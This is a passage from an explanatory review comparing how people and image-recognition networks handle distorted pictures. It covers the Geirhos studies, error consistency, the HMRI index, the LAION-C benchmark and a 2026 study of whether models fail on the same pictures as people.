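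Viewing time matters because the brain can re-examine a picture by sending signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones, whereas a standard network processes it once. Showing the picture briefly and then replacing it with random noise limits this feedback as much as possible. This makes sense for comparing the two kinds of processing, but it can understate how well people recognise objects when they have time, so a model that beats people at 200 milliseconds might still lose to someone who studies the picture.

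People in the 2018 experiments had about ten minutes of practice, mainly to learn where the 16 buttons were. It is unclear whether the distortions were equally new to people and networks. Dodge and Karam considered it unfair to compare people with networks that had only seen clean pictures, since people may have seen noise and blur before. Geirhos and colleagues replied that nobody had grown up seeing many of the exact distortions they used, such as random shifts of the waves that make up a picture, so people must be able to generalise.

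### The gap narrows in 2021

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison with 52 models. They added sketches, silhouettes and three other kinds of altered picture, for 17 test sets in all, and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people. This time several people saw the same pictures, so the researchers could compare answers image by image.

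The best models now did better than people on most of the test sets. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures also had a higher average accuracy than people across all 17 sets. Training on more pictures brought the largest improvement. Fairly ordinary networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did very well, beating a small transformer trained only on the contest's 1.2 million. Transformers still had some advantage over standard convolutional networks when both were trained on the smaller set.

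Other changes helped less. Models that learn without labels were generally no more robust than ordinary ones. Three versions of one such method, SimCLR, were more robust to noise and low contrast, but ordinary networks trained on the same altered pictures did just as well. Adversarial training made networks worse at handling random damage, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

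The comparison may favour the models. The pictures for the 2018 experiments came from ImageNet's training set, and twelve of the 17 test sets in 2021 reused them. Many of the models had therefore trained on undamaged versions of the test pictures, while people had never seen them. This cannot explain the progress since 2018, because the older networks had the same advantage and still did worse than people, but it could explain part of a model's narrow win over people.

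The researchers also measured how closely each model matched people by averaging the squared difference between their accuracies across all levels of distortion. A model that is 10 points more accurate than people gets the same score as one that is 10 points less accurate, so a model that already outperforms people scores as less similar to them when it improves.

### Error consistency

A person and a network can both classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly and still fail on completely different ones. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency, which measures how much their errors overlap. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two raters.

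Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two accuracies, and let *o* be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the expected share would be

$$e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}.$$

With two accuracies of 80 percent, *e* is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. These are some possible results on 100 pictures:

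| Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | *o* | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

In the third row, the person and the network agree on 68 pictures, no more than expected by chance. Despite its name, the measure counts shared correct answers as well as shared errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann kept the name because errors are rarer and more informative about how someone recognises things.

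The 2014 counts for Karpathy and GoogLeNet give a real example. Both were right on 1,352 of the 1,500 clean photographs and both were wrong on 30, so *o* is 0.921. Their accuracies imply an *e* of 0.888, so $\kappa$ is about 0.30.

A network that is much less accurate than people must have a low error consistency with them, even if it fails on every picture that they get wrong. For example, if a person is right on 95 percent of pictures and a network on 60 percent, they can both be right on at most 60 percent and both wrong on at most 5 percent. So *o* is at most 0.65, *e* is 0.59, and $\kappa$ is at most 0.15.

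In the 2021 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found a substantial gap in error consistency between people and models, even models as accurate as people. Most models, including those trained by very different methods, failed on much the same pictures, but people failed on different ones. Models trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many pictures often agreed better with people. Some of that improvement may reflect the limit above, since their accuracy also moved closer to people's.

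### People against the full range of damage

In 2024 Shen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about the models. They used their continuous scale of lost visual information, *v*, to compare 21 models with 7,718 people on Mechanical Turk under 14 corruptions. The people gave about 70,000 answers for corrupted pictures and 50,000 for clean ones.

The earlier laboratory experiments used a few carefully tested people. Geirhos and colleagues defend this approach because a laboratory controls the screen, the viewing distance and the exact timing. An online study has much less of this control but gives a better estimate of how the average person performs. Shen and colleagues used qualification tests and sanity checks to exclude people who had misunderstood the task or were clicking at random.

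They wrote $s_h(v)$ for people's accuracy at damage level *v* and $s_m(v)$ for the model's, and defined a score that counts only the levels where people lead:

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; s_h(v)-s_m(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h(v)\,dv}.$$

HMRI stands for Human-Relative Model Robustness Index. If people average 80 percent accuracy over the scale and lead a model by an average of 12 points, the model's score is 1 − 12/80 = 0.85. A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every level.

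No model reached 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise, but the three best, including a large transformer called DINOv2, overtook people once more than about 85 percent of the visual information was gone. People's accuracy stays high for most of the scale and then drops quickly, while the best models can still use some of the signal in very heavy noise. At those levels, these models also did better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, while people did about equally well on both.

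The gap was largest for blur. Shen and colleagues published enough detail on an ordinary ResNet-50 to work out people's average accuracy as well:

| Average accuracy over the scale (%) | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84 | 53 | 69 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82 | 47 | 65 |
| Frost | 81 | 43 | 58 |

The fine-tuning used only about 12,000 pictures, damaged to varying degrees on the same continuous scale. It closed roughly half of the gap for the two blurs and about two fifths for frost.

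Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and models is larger than the 2021 study had suggested. Their evidence is good for ordinary networks and for blur, but an HMRI below 1 is weak evidence that people are better overall. A model could score below 1 if it trailed people by one point over half the scale, even if it led by 20 points over the other half. The index does not require people to match the model across the whole scale.

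### LAION-C: distortions that the web does not contain

Li and colleagues built LAION-C for models that had already met noise and blur in web pictures. Its six distortions should be new to models and people alike:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short, slightly bent strokes.
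- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five levels. The researchers set the strongest so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer did no better than chance.

Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures in a darkened room, giving 11,400 answers. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and another two to answer, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. They had practised on other distortions so they could not get used to the six in the test.

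The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. The last two columns cover the 18 models for which Li and colleagues list full results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | Best model | Models above the average person | Models above the best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 2 | 0 |
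| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 11 | 9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 6 | 5 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 12 | 10 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 9 | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people. This is right overall, and the best models lead the average person by about 20 points. This is a large change from 2018, when people beat every network under most distortions. People in Li's study had over ten times as long to look at each picture as people in 2018, so the models' lead does not depend on giving people only a very brief glimpse.

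Nearly all of EVA-02's lead over the best people comes from the shapes and the checkerboard. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines together, EVA-02 averages 63.3 percent and the best people average 64.0. The average person beats 14 of the 18 models on Mosaic and 16 on Glitched, and people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. If Li and colleagues had chosen six distortions that break up outlines, EVA-02 and the best people might have tied.

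The 55.2 percent for the "best person" combines the highest human score on each of the six distortions. Each participant saw only two distortions, so these scores come from up to six people, each the best in a group of about six. Choosing the top scorers raises the human figure, which makes the models' overall win more convincing. But each of those scores comes from only 300 pictures, so its margin of error is about 5 or 6 points. EVA-02 and the best person differ by less than that on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines.

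The size of the lead on shapes and stickers is somewhat uncertain. The main results for ViT-H, another transformer, are 64.4 percent on shapes and 24.6 percent on stickers, but its figures for the five separate levels average about 12 and 45 percent. The two sets of figures agree for the other four distortions, so the error may be confined to shapes and stickers.

A model may score highly without recognising the object. At the strongest level, shapes or stickers cover more than 90 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues think that the models sometimes use the background that is still visible. For example, a strip of sea between the stickers makes "boat" or "fish" a good guess. Using the background is a legitimate way to find the right label, but it could fail when an object is somewhere unusual.

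The two EVA models had also trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may help them with covered objects. If so, these distortions were not entirely new to them. That explanation does not fully fit the results of two BEiT models, which had similar training and did well on stickers but scored only about 12 percent on shapes.

As in 2018, a model trained on distorted pictures did much better. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on about 336,000 of them, and its accuracy rose from 45 to 81 percent on Mosaic and from 51 to 94 percent on Vertical Lines. The distorted pictures therefore contain a good deal of information that neither people nor models without this training use.

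### Do models fail on the same pictures as people?

Error consistency between people and models on LAION-C ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use different strategies from people. However, only one person classified each picture, so error consistency between two people can't be measured. If it were only 0.45, a model at 0.4 would be behaving much like a person.

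Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, make that comparison, using the answers from the 2021 experiments. They also deal with the problem that one step of added noise and one step of blur may not be equally hard. For each distortion at each strength, they converted people's accuracies *p* to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and computed

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}.$$

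Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average log-odds on the distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. If accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.6, $\Delta$ is −2.6.

These scores fell into four groups, from nearly undamaged pictures to ones that people could not recognise. Xu and colleagues left out the unrecognisable group when they ranked the models, because agreement between guesses does not show how people or models see. In the other groups, people's mistakes depended more on how hard the pictures were than on the kind of distortion.

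Two people usually agreed with each other more than a person agreed with a model, and no model came close to the human level of agreement overall. Models that combine images and language, such as CLIP, were the most consistently similar to people. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate. On very hard pictures, the transformers made the more human-like errors, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy noise and blur.

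Xu and colleagues also checked whether people and models chose the same wrong answer. For example, if a person and a network both misclassify a cat, they agree if both say "dog", but not if one says "dog" and the other "bear". On moderately hard pictures, some models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. As the damage got worse, people agreed less with each other too, presumably because the pictures no longer resembled any particular wrong answer.

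The results for very hard pictures need some caution because convolutional networks lose so much accuracy on them that they could not have a high error consistency with people. The image-and-language models had different training data from most of the other models, so their similarity to people may come from the data, the captions or the design. Many of the models are several years old. Only four people classified each set of pictures, which gives only a rough idea of how much people in general agree.
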